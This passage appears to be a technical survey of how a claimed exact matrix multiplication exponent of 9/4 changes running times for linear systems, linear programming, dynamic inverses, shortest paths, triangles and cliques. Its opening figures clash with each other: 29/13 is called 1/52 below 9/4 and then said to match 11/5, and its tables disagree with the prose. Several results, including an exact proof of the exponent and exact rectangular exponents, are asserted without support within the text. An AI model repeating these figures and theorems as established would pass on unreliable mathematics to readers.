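(45/4 − 16/4)/(13/4) = 29/13 ≈ 2.231.

This is 1/52 below 9/4. Nie (2021) supplied the missing estimate in *Matrix anti-concentration inequalities with applications* and obtained the exponent (3ω−4)/(ω−1). For ω = 9/4, this is (11/4)/(5/4) = 11/5, which matches the simple calculation.

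A method from September 2026 is faster still and does not use fast matrix multiplication. Kelner (2026), in *Solving Linear Systems in Õ(mn log(κ/ε)) Bit Operations*, builds on John Dixon's 1982 algorithm, which finds the digits of an exact solution one at a time, starting with the last. Dixon's algorithm needs the inverse of A modulo some number R, and computing it would already take n^ω operations. Kelner instead solves the slightly different system (A + I/R)x = b for a large R. Substituting x = Rz gives (RA + I)z = b, where RA + I is the identity modulo R, so its inverse modulo R is also the identity.

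For example, the single equation 3x = 1 with R = 10 becomes 31z = 1. The algorithm keeps a remainder r, which starts at 1. In each step, the next digit d of z is r modulo 10, and the new remainder is (r − d)/10 − 3d. The remainders are 1, −3, −22 and −27, and the digits are 1, 7, 8 and 3. So z ends in 3871, and 31 × 3871 = 120,001 ends in 0001, as it should. A version of Euclid's algorithm recovers the fraction z = 1/31 from enough digits, which gives x = 10/31 ≈ 0.323. A larger R brings x closer to 1/3. The remainders never exceed 31 in absolute value, so the numbers stay short.

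For n equations, each of the 6n + 2 steps multiplies A by one vector of short numbers. Reaching a relative error of ε takes about mn·log(κ/ε) bit operations in total, up to further logarithmic factors. The table gives the exponents for entries of logarithmic length when κ and 1/ε are at most polynomial in n.

| Nonzero entries | Peng and Vempala | Nie | Kelner | Dense elimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
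| n | 2.231 | 2.2 | 2 | 2.25 |
| n^1.1 | 2.231 | 2.22 | 2.1 | 2.25 |
| n^1.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

All three sparse methods lose their advantage at n^1.25 nonzero entries, and below that Kelner's is always the fastest.

None of this contradicts the lower bound of 9/4. The proof for inversion uses a matrix that contains two dense matrices, and so has on the order of n² nonzero entries, and it uses n² numbers from the inverse. A sparse solver takes far fewer numbers as input and returns only n. Even computing the whole inverse of a sparse matrix can take fewer operations than multiplying two dense matrices. Peng and Vempala cite an algorithm by Eberly and colleagues that computes the inverse over a finite field in O(n^2.28) operations. When it was found, the best bound for dense products was about n^2.37.

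Dense systems can also be solved in fewer than n^(9/4) operations if their condition number κ is small. For general matrices, the conjugate gradient method applied to AᵀAx = Aᵀb needs on the order of κ·log(1/ε) products with A and Aᵀ to reach accuracy ε. Each product takes about n² operations, so the total is below n^(9/4) when κ is smaller than n^(1/4) by a polynomial factor.

*The matrix-vector complexity of Ax = b* (2026) proves that no method restricted to matrix-vector products can do better in general. *A Simple Complexity Lower Bound for Solving Ax = b* (2026) gives a shorter proof and credits the bound to Dereziński, Epperly and Meyer. The bound does not apply to elimination, which works directly with the entries of A.

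### Linear programming

A linear program asks for nonnegative numbers x₁, …, x_n that satisfy Ax = b and minimize a linear cost cᵀx. Vaidya solved such programs in O(n^2.5) time in 1989. Cohen, Lee and Song (2018), in *Solving Linear Programs in the Current Matrix Multiplication Time*, reduced the time to

n^ω + n^(2.5−α/2) + n^(2+1/6),

multiplied by log(n/δ) for a relative accuracy of δ and by a factor of n^o(1). With ω = 9/4 and the dual exponent α = 1/2, the three exponents are

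- ω = 2.25
- 2.5 − α/2 = 2.5 − 0.25 = 2.25
- 2 + 1/6 ≈ 2.167

Linear programs therefore take n^(9/4+o(1)) time.

The first two terms come from maintaining an inverse. The algorithm is an interior-point method, which approaches the best solution in about √n steps. Each step needs the inverse of AWAᵀ, where W is a diagonal matrix of weights that change a little from step to step. Computing a new inverse at each step would take n^(1/2+9/4) = n^2.75 operations. Cohen and colleagues let small changes accumulate and update the inverse only when many weights have changed.

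It takes about √r steps for r weights to change enough to matter, as Jiang, Song and colleagues (2020) explain in *Faster Dynamic Matrix Inverse for Faster LPs*. Repairs after n^t changes therefore occur about n^(1/2−t/2) times, and each requires a rectangular product of shape (1,t,1). Together they have exponent

1/2 − t/2 + ω(t).

This is 2.25 at t = 1/2 and at t = 1, and lower in between. At t = 0.7, it is 0.15 + 2.057 = 2.207.

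The third term comes from the changes still waiting for a repair. There can be up to n^t of them, so each of the √n steps takes about n^(1+t) extra operations, for a total of n^(1.5+t). If α were above 2/3, the best threshold would be t = 2/3, where this total and the repairs both have exponent 2 + 1/6. At t = 1/2, the extra operations total only n².

By this count, waiting for n^0.6 changes would lower the exponent of the second term to about 2.217 and keep the exponent for the waiting changes at 2.1. The initial inversion would then be the only part that takes n^(9/4) operations.

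*A Deterministic Linear Program Solver in Current Matrix Multiplication Time* (2019) later removed the randomness from the algorithm. Jiang and colleagues lowered the last term to n^(2+1/18), which would give a total of n^2.055 if ω were 2. With ω = 9/4, the last term was already the smallest, so their improvement doesn't change the total.

The survey *Optimization in Theory and Practice* (2025) calls it remarkable that solving a linear program takes about as much time as multiplying two matrices. Jiang and colleagues describe n^ω as the minimum time for inverting a matrix, "i.e., finding any feasible solution" to Ax = b. The bound for inversion is now a theorem, but finding a feasible solution requires solving only one system, which might be easier than inverting the matrix. The exponent of linear programming is therefore known only to lie between 2 and 9/4.

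Semidefinite programs generalize linear programs by making the unknown a matrix. *A Matrix Lee-Sidford Barrier and Faster Semidefinite Programming* (2026) already uses the new exponents, including ω(1,2,2/3) = 3 and ω(2,1,1) ≤ 25/8. Both agree with the general formula for rectangular matrices, and 25/8 is now exact. The paper's general bounds require an exponent that some algorithm achieves, so it substitutes a number slightly above 9/4 and avoids the common error of substituting 9/4 itself.

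### Updating an inverse one entry at a time

Suppose a program has computed A⁻¹ and then one entry of A changes. Sherman and Morrison's formula of 1950 updates the whole inverse in O(n²) operations. If entry (i,j) of A grows by d, the new inverse is

A⁻¹ − d·(column i of A⁻¹)·(row j of A⁻¹)/(1 + d·(A⁻¹)_ji).

This is wasteful for a program that needs only a few entries of the inverse between updates. In *Dynamic Matrix Inverse*, van den Brand, Nanongkai and Saranurak (2019) extend an idea of Piotr Sankowski's to postpone most of the work. They write the current matrix as A = A₀T, where A₀ is an older version with a known inverse. After t changes, T and T⁻¹ differ from the identity in at most t columns. Computing one entry of A⁻¹ = T⁻¹A₀⁻¹ then requires only one row of T⁻¹, which has at most t + 1 nonzero entries, and one column of A₀⁻¹.

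The algorithm splits T into T₁T₂, with the most recent changes in T₂. It uses two thresholds, n^u and n^v, with u ≤ v:

- For each update or query, it computes only the entries of T₂ that it needs. There are about n^u of them, and each takes about n^v operations, for a total of n^(u+v).
- After every n^u updates, it merges T₂ into T₁. This takes n^ω(1,u,v) operations, or n^(ω(1,u,v)−u) per update.
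- After every n^v updates, it computes the full inverse again and starts afresh. This takes n^ω(v) operations, or n^(ω(v)−v) per update.

By spreading the large computations over later updates, the algorithm keeps every single update within these bounds.

With the rectangular exponents of 2019, the best thresholds gave n^1.407 per update and query. Uznański inserted the new exponents and found u ≈ 0.50324 and v ≈ 0.80668. All three terms are then equal:

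- u + v ≈ 1.3099
- ω(1,u,v) − u ≈ 1.8131 − 0.5032 = 1.3099
- ω(v) − v = 1 + 1/(4v) ≈ 1.3099

Each update or query therefore takes O(n^1.30992) operations, after n^(9/4+o(1)) operations of preprocessing.

If every rectangular product took only as long as reading and writing the matrices, u = 1/2 and v = 3/4 would give n^1.25. The rectangular exponents are exact, so this algorithm cannot reach that bound, and no other choice of the thresholds u and v lowers its exponent below 1.3099. A different algorithm might still be faster. Van den Brand and colleagues gave a lower bound that matches their algorithm and would be n^1.25 in the ideal case, but it depends on conjectures about "hinted" matrix–vector products.

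When a whole column changes at once and each query asks for a row of the inverse, a simpler version with one threshold n^e takes

n^(1+e) + n^(ω(e)−e)

operations. At e = 1/2, both exponents are 1.5, compared with 1.529 in 2019. Here the algorithm does reach the bound it would have had with ω = 2, because it only needs α to be at least 1/2.

Column updates also have an unconditional lower bound. Inserting two n by n matrices A and B into the identity matrix of side 3n, as in the proof for inversion, takes 2n column updates, and n row queries then return the product AB. For an algorithm that uses only arithmetic operations, these 3n steps take at least n^(9/4)/2 operations, so the average step takes at least n^(5/4)/6. The exponent is therefore between 1.25 and 1.5. With single-entry updates, inserting A and B takes 2n² updates, so the same argument gives a lower bound only on the order of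 n^(1/4) operations per step.

### Reachability and distances in a changing graph

The single-entry algorithm also keeps track of whether one vertex of a directed graph can be reached from another. Let M be the matrix that has a separate variable for every edge of the graph and zeros elsewhere. Then

(I − M)⁻¹ = I + M + M² + …,

and entry (s,t) is the sum, over all walks from s to t, of the products of their edge variables. It is nonzero exactly when t can be reached from s. In a graph with the edges 1→2 and 2→3, for example, entry (1,3) is the product of the two edge variables, and deleting either edge makes it zero.

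A program replaces the variables with random numbers modulo a large prime, which rarely turns a nonzero expression into zero. Inserting or deleting an edge changes one entry of M, so each update takes O(n^1.30992) time, while searching the whole graph again can take n² time. For a fixed pair of vertices, the program can store the current answer and return it in constant time. Because the program computes modulo a prime, its time bound relies on the rectangular exponents over finite fields, which Amanov and colleagues established.

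Similar reductions give the same update time for the rank and determinant of a changing matrix and for the size of a maximum matching. If each change to a bipartite graph adds or removes a vertex on a fixed side, along with all its edges, the column version maintains the matching size in n^(1.5+o(1)) time per change.

Distances are harder, because the inverse shows whether a path exists but not how long it is. Van den Brand, Karczmarz and Patel's *Dynamic Distances Without Matrix Inverse* (2026) uses the powers of the adjacency matrix A instead. Entry (s,t) of the ℓ-th power counts the walks of ℓ steps from s to t, so the distance is the smallest ℓ for which this entry is nonzero. The algorithm maintains a factorization A = KCK⁻¹, where C is simple enough that its powers are easy to compute. An update changes almost every entry of K, but a pair of thin matrices can describe the change.

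For a parameter k, an update takes about nk operations plus n/k² times the cost of multiplying an n by k matrix by a k by k matrix. With the older rectangular exponents, the best choice of k gave n^1.58. To recompute it, let k = n^x. The formula for rectangles gives ω(1,x,x) = (2+x)²/4, so the two exponents are

1 + x and (2+x)²/4 + 1 − 2x = 2 − x + x²/4.

They are equal when x² − 8x + 4 = 0, so x = 4 − 2√3 ≈ 0.536. Updates and distance queries in an unweighted directed graph therefore take about n^1.536 time.

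## Recomputing the cost of distances and paths in graphs

The usual task for a static graph is to find the distances between all pairs of its n vertices. Searching from every vertex can take n³ steps. Most of the faster algorithms combine a rectangular matrix product with a direct search, and a parameter divides the work between them. The total time is lowest when both take the same time.

Updating such a running time requires finding the equation for the parameter in the original paper, inserting the formula for ω(k), solving again, and checking that no other step has become the slowest. Substituting 9/4 into a final formula that contains only ω is not enough, because such formulas usually assume that the rectangular matrices are cut into square ones.

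### Zwick's algorithm for directed graphs

*All Pairs Shortest Paths using Bridging Sets and Rectangular Matrix Multiplication* (Zwick, 2008) gives the standard algorithm for unweighted directed graphs. It relies on the (min,+)-product of two matrices A and B, whose entry (i,j) is the smallest of the sums a_ik + b_kj over all k. If A and B contain the lengths of known paths, their (min,+)-product contains the lengths of the shortest paths formed by joining a path from A to a path from B.

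Like OR, the minimum has no inverse, so the algorithm first encodes it in an ordinary product. For example, the row (1,2) and the column (2,3) have the sums 3 and 5. Replacing each number x by 10^(3−x) turns the row into (100,10) and the column into (10,1), and their ordinary product is 1000 + 10 = 1010. The leading digit stands for 10³, so the minimum is 6 − 3 = 3. Any base larger than the number of terms works. If the entries go up to s, the encoded numbers have about s digits, and each operation takes about s times as long.

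Long paths therefore make the encoding require more computation, but they also allow a smaller product. Zwick's algorithm works in rounds. After each round it has found all distances along shortest paths of up to s edges, and s grows by a factor of 3/2 from one round to the next. If a shortest path has between 2s/3 and s edges, every vertex in its middle third is at most 2s/3 edges from either end, so the previous round has already found both distances. The algorithm needs only one such vertex for each path. It picks each vertex with probability (9 ln n)/s, so the chance of missing all s/3 vertices in the middle third is at most 1/n³.

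Write s = n^(1−r). Up to a logarithmic factor, the sample has n^r vertices, and the round requires a (min,+)-product of an n by n^r matrix and an n^r by n matrix. There are two ways to compute it:

- The encoded product takes n^ω(r) operations on numbers with n^(1−r) digits, so its exponent is 1 − r + ω(r).
- Trying all sums directly has exponent 2 + r.

The first exponent falls as r grows and the second rises, so the slowest round is the one where they are equal. This is the balance equation in Zwick's paper, with μ for the solution:

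ω(μ) = 1 + 2μ.

If we substitute ω(r) = 1 + r + 1/(4r), which holds for r ≥ 1/2, the exponent of the encoded product becomes 2 + 1/(4r). This equals 2 + r when r = 1/2, so μ = 1/2 and the algorithm takes n^(2.5+o(1)) time. The table compares the two methods in different rounds.

| Edges on the path, s | r | Encoded product | Direct method |
|---|---|---|---|
| constant | 1 | 2.25 | 3 |
| n^0.2 | 0.8 | 2.3125 | 2.8 |
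| n^0.4 | 0.6 | 2.417 | 2.6 |
| n^0.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| n^0.7 | 0.3 | 2.7 | 2.3 |

The algorithm uses the faster method in each round, and the rounds for paths of about √n edges take the most time. There are only O(log n) rounds, so their number does not affect the exponent.

With the rectangular exponents known before October, μ was about 0.5275 and the algorithm ran in time n^2.5275. Zwick had pointed out that it would reach n^2.5 even if ω were above 2, as long as ω(1/2) = 2. ω is exactly 9/4, as OpenAI proved in November, and ω(1/2) is 2, so the algorithm now runs in time n^2.5. Faster matrix multiplication cannot reduce this exponent further, because ω(1/2) cannot be less than 2.

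Zwick's paper also gives the exponent 2 + 1/(4−ω) for when only square products are used. With ω = 9/4 this is 2.571, which is worse than the exponent known before OpenAI's proof.

The same calculation works for graphs with integer edge weights between −n^t and n^t and no negative cycles. The encoded numbers become n^t times as long, and the balance changes to ω(μ) = 1 + 2μ − t. Inserting the formula for ω(μ) gives 4μ² − 4tμ − 1 = 0, so

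μ = (t + √(t² + 1))/2.

For weights up to n^0.25, the exponent 2 + μ is 2.640, whereas it would be 2.625 if ω were 2. For weights up to n^0.75, μ reaches 1 and the algorithm is no faster than n³.

In unweighted graphs, a faster (min,+)-product can still speed up the slowest rounds. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gives an algorithm that computes this product for N by N integer matrices in O(N^2.9995) time instead of N³. When r = 1/2, the round's product consists of n products of √n by √n matrices, so even this small saving brings the round below n^2.5. Uznański combined the algorithm with the new rectangular exponents to compute all distances in O(n^2.4999) time. *Simple, Faster (min, +) Matrix Multiplication and APSP* (Saha and Ye, 2026) lowers 2.9995 to 2.9964, and the balance then gives an exponent of about 2.4991 for all distances.

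### Seidel's algorithm for undirected graphs

If the edges have no direction, the exponent drops to ω. For a connected graph, Raimund Seidel's 1995 algorithm reduces the problem to one with all distances halved, computes the halved distances, and then recovers the original ones.

1. Compute A², and join any two vertices that are one or two edges apart. In the new graph, a distance d becomes d/2, rounded up.
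2. Compute the matrix D′ of all distances in the new graph by the same method.
3. Compute D′A, and use it to decide whether each original distance is 2d′ or 2d′ − 1, where d′ is the corresponding entry of D′.

Entry (i,j) of D′A is the sum of the new distances from i to all neighbours of j. In the original graph, the distance from i to a neighbour of j differs from the distance to j by at most 1. If the distance to j is even, then after halving and rounding up, no neighbour of j is closer to i than j is. If it is odd, no neighbour is farther from i than j is, and the neighbour before j on a shortest path from i is closer. So the original distance is odd exactly when the average of the new distances from i to j's neighbours is less than the new distance to j.

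Take a path through the vertices 1, 2, 3 and 4. The new distances from vertex 1 to vertices 2, 3 and 4 are 1, 1 and 2. The only neighbour of vertex 4 is vertex 3, whose new distance of 1 is less than 2, so the original distance to vertex 4 is odd and equals 2·2 − 1 = 3. The neighbours of vertex 3 are at new distances 1 and 2. Their average, 1.5, is not less than 1, so the original distance to vertex 3 is even and equals 2·1 = 2.

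After about log₂ n halvings, every pair of vertices is adjacent and the recursion stops. Each level needs two matrix products, so the whole algorithm takes n^(9/4+o(1)) operations. The matrices contain only integers, so Pass's algorithm can multiply them. The third step fails in directed graphs because an edge from k to j does not limit how far k is from i.

The exponent 9/4 is only an upper bound for computing distances. Distances are not polynomials in the entries of A, so the November theorem about arithmetic circuits does not apply to them. However, Boolean products can be reduced to undirected distances, using the same three-layer graph as for transitive closure but with undirected edges. A vertex in the first layer and one in the third are two edges apart if the Boolean product has a 1 in the corresponding position. Otherwise they are at least four edges apart, since any path between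 these layers has an even number of edges. Even an algorithm that overestimates distances by a factor of less than 2 would therefore compute the Boolean product. The exponent for Boolean products is known only to lie between 2 and 9/4, so the same is true of undirected distances.

The same upper bound holds for directed graphs if the distances only need to be approximate. A second algorithm in Zwick's paper handles nonnegative real weights and finds all distances to within a factor of 1 + ε in n^ω/ε time, up to logarithmic factors. With ω = 9/4, this is n^(9/4+o(1)) for any fixed ε.

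### Minimum witnesses

If a Boolean product has a 1 in position (i,j), there is an index k, called a witness, with a_ik = b_kj = 1. Finding a witness for every such entry takes about as long as computing the product. Finding the smallest witness for each entry is harder, and the standard method divides the inner indices into blocks of size n^r.

The method first computes a separate Boolean product for each of the n^(1−r) blocks, which takes time with exponent 1 − r + ω(r). For each position (i,j), it then finds the first block whose product has a 1 there and tries all n^r indices in that block. Over all positions, this takes time with exponent 2 + r. Zwick's algorithm has the same two exponents, so r = 1/2 and the time is n^(2.5+o(1)). For 10,000 × 10,000 matrices, this means 100 blocks of 100 indices each.

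### Hamming distances

The Hamming distance between two vectors is the number of positions in which they differ. For n vectors of length n with arbitrary symbols, comparing all pairs directly takes n³ steps.

Once the symbols are numbered, the Hamming distance between each pair of vectors of length n follows from two counts: the positions where the first vector's entry is at most the second's, and the positions where it is at least the second's. Positions with equal entries are in both counts, so the sum is n plus the number of agreements. For (1,2,3) and (1,3,2), both counts are 2, so the sum is 4, which means one agreement and a Hamming distance of 2.

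Computing such a count for all pairs is called a dominance product. Alman and Vassilevska Williams describe a technique for it that goes back to Jiří Matoušek. For each position, the technique sorts the 2n entries that occur there in either matrix and cuts the sorted list into groups of n^σ. If two entries lie in different groups, their groups determine which is larger. One matrix product counts all of these comparisons, with one inner index for each combination of a position and a group. There are about n^(2−σ) such combinations, so the exponent is ω(2−σ). The technique compares entries in the same group directly, which takes n^(2σ) steps for each group, or n^(2+σ) in total.

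Setting the two equal and writing ρ for 2 + σ gives the balance that Uznański uses,

ρ = ω(4 − ρ).

The inner dimension is now larger than n. With k = 4 − ρ, the equation becomes 1 + k + 1/(4k) = 4 − k, or 8k² − 12k + 1 = 0. Its larger solution is k = (3 + √7)/4 ≈ 1.411, which gives ρ = (13 − √7)/4 ≈ 2.589. (The smaller solution, about 0.089, lies outside the range of the formula.)

Cutting the long inner dimension into pieces of length n would replace ω(k) with k + 5/4, giving k = 1.375 and ρ = 2.625. Treating the product as a rectangle instead lowers the exponent by about 0.036.

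### Bottleneck paths and the (max,min)-product

Suppose every road in a network has a weight limit, and we want to know the heaviest truck that can get from each place to every other. This is the all-pairs bottleneck paths problem. A route's limit is the smallest limit of any road on it, and we want the route with the largest limit. One step in solving the problem is a (max,min)-product, whose entry (i,j) is the largest of the values min(a_ik, b_kj). If one route from i to j has limits of 12 and 7 tonnes and another has limits of 9 and 8, the entry is 8. Squaring the matrix about log₂ n times with this product gives the answer for routes of any length.

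Ran Duan and Seth Pettie's 2009 algorithm computes a (max,min)-product in about n^((3+ω)/2) time. In outline, it sorts the entries of a matrix by size and divides them into t groups, splitting crowded rows so that each row has at most n/t entries in a group. About t Boolean products show which group contains the answer for each pair (i,j), and a search through that group's n/t candidates then finds it. The products take about t·n^ω steps and the searches take about n³/t. For ω = 9/4, these are equal at t = n^(3/8), which gives a running time of about n^2.625. The best bound on ω known in August 2026 gave an exponent of 2.686.

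Rectangular products do not seem to help with the (max,min)-product. Computing it requires identifying which group contains the answer, so the t results have to stay separate, and each comes from a square product. The dominance product requires only the total count over all groups, so a single product with a long inner dimension can add up the contributions. Lincoln, Polak and Vassilevska Williams (2020), in *Monochromatic Triangles, Intermediate Matrix Products, and Convolutions*, also report gains from rectangular products for only some of the problems in this class.

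If ω had been 2, almost all of these problems would have had the exponent 2.5, and Lincoln and colleagues looked for reductions that would explain the coincidence. One reduction computes minimum witnesses with a (min,max)-product, which is the (max,min)-product with the signs reversed. It replaces each 1 in column k of the first matrix with k, each 1 in the second matrix with −∞, and all zeros with +∞, so that the smallest maximum is the smallest witness. Another reduction uses the (min,max)-product to compute distances in unweighted directed graphs.

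Minimum witnesses now have exponent 2.5 and the (max,min)-product has 2.625, so a faster algorithm for the product would speed up minimum witnesses only if its exponent fell below 2.5. *Universe Reduction for APSP* (2026) had seemed to rule that out by proving that the (min,max)-product has no algorithm with an exponent below 2.5 unless weighted shortest paths have a truly subcubic one. A truly subcubic algorithm for weighted shortest paths has since appeared, so this lower bound no longer holds.

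A related problem is to find the earliest possible arrival for every pair of stations in a train timetable. Each edge is a train with a departure time, and a valid route must take its trains in nondecreasing order of time. Solving this problem also takes about n^((3+ω)/2) time, which is now n^2.625.

### Monotone (min,+)-products

The (min,+)-product is much easier to compute if the entries of one matrix are integers between 1 and n and never decrease along a row. The best randomized algorithms for this case also have exponent (3+ω)/2, and *Deterministic Monotone Min-Plus Product and Convolution* (2026) gives an equally fast deterministic algorithm.

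The randomized method works with remainders modulo a random prime p. Remainders are less than p, so encoding them as powers produces numbers only about p digits long, and the products take about p·n^ω steps. For about one in p of the n³ combinations, the sum matches the correct minimum modulo p without being equal to it, and the algorithm has to remove these false matches. It can find them quickly because neighbouring entries in a monotone row mostly share their leading digits. With ω = 9/4, the products take about p·n^(9/4) steps and removing the false matches takes about n³/p. These are equal at p = n^(3/8), which again gives an exponent of 2.625. The products are square when the inputs are, so the rectangular formula doesn't lower the exponent further.

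Without such structure, the exponent for weighted graphs stays just below 3, and the new rectangular bounds hardly change it. In *Faster Deterministic All-Pairs Shortest Paths with Real Edge Weights*, using ω(1/2) = 2 lowers the exponent from 2.99306 to 2.99297.

### Lowest common ancestors

In a directed graph without cycles, a lowest common ancestor of u and v is a vertex that can reach both and has no descendant that can also reach both. The problem of finding one arises in family trees and in the class hierarchies of programming languages. *All-Pairs LCA in DAGs* (Grandoni, Italiano and colleagues, 2020) gives an algorithm that combines rectangular (max,min)-products with Boolean products.

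The algorithm first computes which vertices can reach which others, in n^(ω+o(1)) time. It then divides the vertices into at most n^x chains, in which each vertex is an ancestor of the next, and at most 2n^(1−x) antichains, in which no vertex is an ancestor of another.

On a chain, the ancestors of u form an initial segment, so the algorithm only has to store the last one. The last common ancestor of u and v on that chain is the earlier of their two stored vertices. Number all vertices so that every edge leads to a higher number. The best candidate over all chains is then the largest of these minima, which is a (max,min)-product of an n by n^x matrix and an n^x by n matrix. Balancing the groups in Duan and Pettie's method for this shape gives the exponent

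(ω(x) + 2 + x)/2.

Within an antichain, any common ancestor is as good as another, so an ordinary Boolean product with witnesses is enough. Each antichain has at most about n^x vertices, and the total running time of the products for all antichains has exponent 1 − x + ω(x). Choosing between the candidates from chains and antichains requires some care but does not raise the exponent.

The two exponents are equal when ω(x) = 3x, and both are then 1 + 2x. Substituting the formula for ω(x) gives 1 + x + 1/(4x) = 3x, or 8x² − 4x − 1 = 0, so x = (1 + √3)/4 ≈ 0.683. The total exponent is therefore 1 + 2x = (3 + √3)/2 ≈ 2.366, as Uznański found. The first step still has a smaller exponent, 2.25.

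Grandoni and colleagues had obtained an exponent of 2.447. Their formula for square products, (9−ω)/(5−ω), would have given 7/3 ≈ 2.333 if ω were 2, but it gives 2.455 for ω = 9/4, which is again worse than the old result. They also cite a reduction showing that the problem takes at least as long as finding which vertices can be reached from which. This gives a lower bound of n^(9/4−o(1)) only if Boolean products take that long.

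### The exponents side by side

The table lists the exponents that follow from matrix multiplication alone, so it omits the later improvement to 2.4999 for directed distances. Although ω is exactly 9/4, all the current values for these problems are only upper bounds. The old value for Hamming distances comes from the square formula, and rectangular products had already lowered it slightly.

| Problem | Formula for the exponent | Before October 2026 | Now | If ω had been 2 |
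|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances, undirected and unweighted | ω | 2.371 | 2.25 | 2 |
| Distances, directed and unweighted | 2 + μ, where ω(μ) = 1 + 2μ | 2.5275 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Minimum witnesses | 2 + r, where ω(r) = 1 + 2r | 2.5275 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Lowest common ancestors | 1 + 2x, where ω(x) = 3x | 2.447 | 2.366 | 2.333 |
| Hamming distances | ρ, where ρ = ω(4−ρ) | below 2.686 | 2.589 | 2.5 |
| Bottleneck paths, (max,min)-product | (3+ω)/2 | 2.686 | 2.625 | 2.5 |
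| Nondecreasing paths | (3+ω)/2 | 2.686 | 2.625 | 2.5 |
| Monotone (min,+)-product, entries up to n | (3+ω)/2 | 2.686 | 2.625 | 2.5 |

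## Triangles, cliques and the lower bounds that rest on them

Many lower bounds for graph problems in terms of ω are based on the difficulty of deciding whether a graph contains a triangle, meaning three vertices that are all adjacent to one another. Triangle detection and Boolean matrix multiplication both take at most n^(9/4+o(1)) time on a word RAM, and nobody has proved that either needs more than about n² steps. Researchers therefore assume that triangle detection takes n^(ω−o(1)) time and derive lower bounds for other problems from that. They made a similar assumption about larger cliques, but it was disproved in November 2026.

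### Finding triangles

Let A be the adjacency matrix of a graph with n vertices. Entry (i,j) of A² is the number of common neighbours of i and j, so the graph has a triangle exactly when this entry is positive for some edge ij. Given such an edge, we can find the third corner in n steps by trying every vertex. This method, due to Alon Itai and Michael Rodeh, takes n^(9/4+o(1)) time.

Matrix multiplication can also be used to count triangles. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) explains that if A is a graph's adjacency matrix, the sum of the diagonal entries of A³ is six times the number of triangles, because a walk around a triangle can start at any of its three corners and go in either direction. In a graph of four vertices, all adjacent, each vertex is in three triangles and so starts 3·2 = 6 such walks. The sum is 4·6 = 24, so the graph has 24/6 = 4 triangles.

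The triangle count, as a formal polynomial, has exponent exactly 9/4. In a graph with three layers of n vertices, let the matrices A, B and C describe the edges from the first layer to the second, from the second to the third, and from the third back to the first. The number of triangles is the sum of a_ij·b_jk·c_ki over all i, j and k. The derivative of this sum with respect to c_ki is entry (i,k) of AB. By Baur and Strassen's theorem, a circuit that computes the sum with s multiplications and divisions can be turned into one that computes AB with at most 3s, so s is at least n^(9/4)/6.

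But a program that looks for a triangle doesn't have to compute this polynomial, so the bound does not apply to triangle detection.

### Graphs with few edges

For a graph with m edges, Noga Alon, Raphael Yuster and Uri Zwick combined a direct search with a smaller matrix product. Their method uses a degree limit Δ:

1. For each edge with an endpoint of degree at most Δ, go through that endpoint's neighbours and check whether they are adjacent to the other endpoint. This finds every triangle with at least one low-degree vertex, in about mΔ steps.
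2. Any other triangle has three vertices of degree above Δ. The degrees add up to 2m, so there are fewer than 2m/Δ such vertices. Squaring their adjacency matrix takes about (m/Δ)^ω steps.

The two steps take equally long when Δ = m^((ω−1)/(ω+1)), and the total is m^(2ω/(ω+1)). With ω = 9/4, the limit is Δ = m^(5/13) and the running time is

m^((9/2)/(13/4)) = m^(18/13) ≈ m^1.385.

The exponent was 1.407 in August 2026 and would be 4/3 if ω were 2. For m = 10¹³, Δ is 100,000, and each of the two steps takes on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Listing all triangles takes on the order of m^1.5 operations, which is 3 × 10¹⁹ for the same m. When the graph has more than n^1.625 edges, the method is no faster than squaring the whole adjacency matrix.

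The same two steps solve the "all-edges" version of the problem, which is to decide for every edge whether it lies in a triangle. In a graph where all n vertices have about √n neighbours, m is about n^1.5, and the first step alone, with Δ = √n, takes about n² time. Alman and Vassilevska Williams point out that the combined method would also take n² time if ω were 2. With ω = 9/4, its formula gives n^(27/13), or about n^2.077, so fast matrix multiplication does not help on these graphs.

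Alman and Vassilevska Williams's faster algorithms for 3SUM and shortest paths come from a lopsided version of the all-edges problem, in which the two outer layers of the graph have n vertices each and the middle layer has only n^ε. The task is to decide which of up to n^(2−ε/2) given pairs of outer vertices have a common neighbour in the middle. A rectangular product answers this for all n² pairs in n^(2+o(1)) time, but just writing its output takes n² steps. Alman and Vassilevska Williams instead use a 1982 algorithm by Don Coppersmith and skip the operations that contribute only to entries for pairs that were not given. For ε up to 1/18, this takes n^(2−0.063ε) time, which is n^1.9965 at ε = 1/18.

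### Larger cliques

A k-clique is a set of k vertices that are all adjacent. Trying all sets of k vertices takes about n^k steps. In 1985, Jaroslav Nešetřil and Svatopluk Poljak reduced the problem to finding triangles. When k is divisible by 3, their method builds a new graph with a vertex for each clique of size k/3 in the original graph, and joins two vertices if their cliques together form a clique of size 2k/3. A triangle in the new graph corresponds to a k-clique in the original. The new graph has at most n^(k/3) vertices, so the search takes n^(ωk/3+o(1)) time, which is n^(3k/4+o(1)) now that ω = 9/4.

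If 3 does not divide k, the three groups have different sizes and the matrices are rectangular. For k = 4, the groups are a pair ab and two single vertices c and d. The first matrix has a row for each pair ab and a column for each c, with a 1 where a, b and c form a triangle. The second matrix is the adjacency matrix, which shows whether c and d are adjacent. If their product is positive in position (ab, d), and a, b and d also form a triangle, the graph has a 4-clique. This is a product of an n² by n matrix and an n by n matrix. By Uznański's formula, its exponent is

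ω(2,1,1) = (2 + 1 + 2)²/8 = 3.125.

For k = 5, the groups have sizes 2, 2 and 1, and ω(2,2,1) = 4. No faster product could lower this exponent, because one of the three matrices has n⁴ entries.

*Finding Small Satisfying Assignments Faster Than Brute Force* (2020) gives a simpler bound for such k. The algorithm tries all choices for the one or two extra vertices and uses square matrix products for the rest. The table compares the two methods.

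| Clique size k | Group sizes | Exponent with rectangular products | Exponent with square products |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1, 1, 1 | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 3.125 | 3.25 |
| 5 | 2, 2, 1 | 4 | 4.25 |
| 6 | 2, 2, 2 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 7 | 3, 2, 2 | 5.333 | 5.5 |
| 8 | 3, 3, 2 | 6.125 | 6.5 |

### Maximum cut

The maximum cut problem is to divide the vertices of a graph into two sides so that as many edges as possible run between the sides. There are 2^n ways to assign n vertices to the sides. Ryan Williams found a faster method in 2005 by turning the problem into a search for triangles in a much larger graph:

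1. Divide the n vertices into three groups of n/3. Each group has 2^(n/3) possible assignments. Make each of these a node of a new graph.
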